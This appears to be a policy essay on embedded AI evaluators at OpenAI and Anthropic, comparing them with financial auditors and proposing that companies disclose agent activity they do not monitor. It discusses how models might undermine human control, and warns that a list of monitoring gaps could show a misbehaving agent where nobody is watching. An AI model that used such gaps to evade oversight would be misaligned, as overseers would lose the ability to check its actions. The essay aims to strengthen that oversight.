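The terms come mainly from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team from Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

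OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

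In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. That is fair, though Apollo did negotiate the valuable right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI denied Apollo something it needed, readers should at least be able to find out.

METR's first long assessment at Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team of about two and a half full-time equivalents worked there for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

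METR also had access to an unredacted part of Anthropic's August assessment that gave a different impression from the public version. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

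This small difference matters because, under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress can put a model over the threshold for "highly capable" if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic must then get outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. A company estimating its own speed-up has some of the same incentive to estimate low as a bank estimating its conduit's losses, whether or not the company acts on it. METR could not have shown how close the estimate was without access to the private version.

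### Are the evaluators as independent as auditors?

METR is more independent than a company's auditor in one respect. Companies pay their auditors, but Anthropic paid METR nothing beyond free use of its models for the work. METR also publishes its reasoning at length, while an auditor usually gives a short opinion.

Financial auditors have much stronger legal backing than AI evaluators. A listed company must have an audit, and must announce publicly when it changes auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients, and requires the lead partner to change every five years. Government-backed inspectors check the auditors' work. AI evaluators have none of these protections unless they negotiate them, and the AI company chooses which evaluators get access.

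Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff would probably fail an auditor's independence test. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Social ties don't prove that METR holds back. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the February assessment, openly criticized Anthropic for not adequately supporting its conclusion. The objection about access is harder to answer, because an evaluator may soften its findings to keep its access.

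Control over publication has also been contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Measures under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The second measure would protect secrets but could also make evaluators more dependent on a single company.

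Anthropic has hired Accenture, a large consulting firm, as another evaluator, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, the sort of commercial overlap that audit rules try to limit. It would be better to pay evaluators from a pooled fund that every developer contributes to and none controls.

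### A disclosure for unmonitored agents

This report proposes a disclosure modelled on the one for unconsolidated VIEs. For each type of agent activity that it doesn't monitor, a company would state what the activity is, how much of it there is, what the agents can do, the worst plausible harm, and why the company doesn't monitor it. The company would give evaluators the details and the public broad categories.

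The invoice company's nightly job might look like this.

| | Version for evaluators | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Invoice matching on another firm's servers | Scheduled jobs |
| Volume | Up to 40 invoices a night | 1–5% of agent actions |
| Permissions | Can read invoices and approve them for payment | Can commit company money |
| Worst plausible harm | $252,000 in false payments | $100,000 to $1 million |
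| Reason | Logging software can't yet reach the host; repair due in March | Technical and temporary |

The harm is the number of invoices a night, times the nights before someone would notice, times the average invoice. With 40 invoices a night averaging $900 and a person checking the results every week, the harm is 40 × 7 × $900 = $252,000. Like the maximum exposure for a VIE, this figure doesn't depend on how likely the company thinks the harm is. Leaks and other harms with no obvious price would need a written description on a separate line.

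The company can measure unlogged activity by comparing its logs with its bills. AI providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text. If a provider bills for 10 million tokens and the logs account for 9.7 million, 3% of the activity is missing from the logs.

The evaluator's most important job would be to find missing entries. Auditors look for unrecorded debts in a similar way. They start with outside evidence, such as a supplier's bill, and check whether the debt appears in the accounts. An evaluator could start with computing bills or access keys and trace a sample to the monitoring records. On Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, this check would have turned up millions of exchanges with no record that the biological filters had flagged anything, despite deliberate attempts to trigger them.

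A named executive should also sign the disclosure, certifying what the company searched, how it searched, and that it has listed every gap it knows about. This is more honest than certifying that the company found every incident. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked Anthropic whether it could now affirm that the three break-ins it had disclosed were the only ones. Anthropic did find a fourth, so answering yes would have been wrong.

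### Cost, privacy and a guide to the gaps

The cost should be modest for a company that already keeps a list of its agents, but many companies don't keep one. The SEC's staff acknowledged that Sarbanes-Oxley had put extraordinary demands on companies and auditors, and regulators later exempted smaller companies from having to get an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. Full disclosure makes the most sense for AI developers and for companies whose agents could harm many other people. The invoice company could keep a one-page list for its own managers and its auditor.

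The disclosure poses less of a privacy problem than detailed logs because it describes types of activity rather than people. A category with only two or three users could still identify them, so the company should combine it with another category in the public version.

The strongest objection is that the disclosure could show attackers, or the agents themselves, where nobody is watching. Broad bands reduce this risk but don't remove it. The version for evaluators would be much more useful to a misbehaving agent, so the company would have to take care to store it where its agents can't read it. For its August risk report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and Slack messages so that it could review a section. The review was useful, and included the criticism that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full, but a model with that access could also read a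 carelessly stored list of monitoring gaps.

Security researchers face this problem with software flaws. They usually tell the manufacturer privately, then publish after it has fixed the flaw or after a deadline, often 90 days. The same approach would work for most monitoring gaps. If a gap is still open at the deadline, the evaluator could publish its existence and broad category, but not its location.
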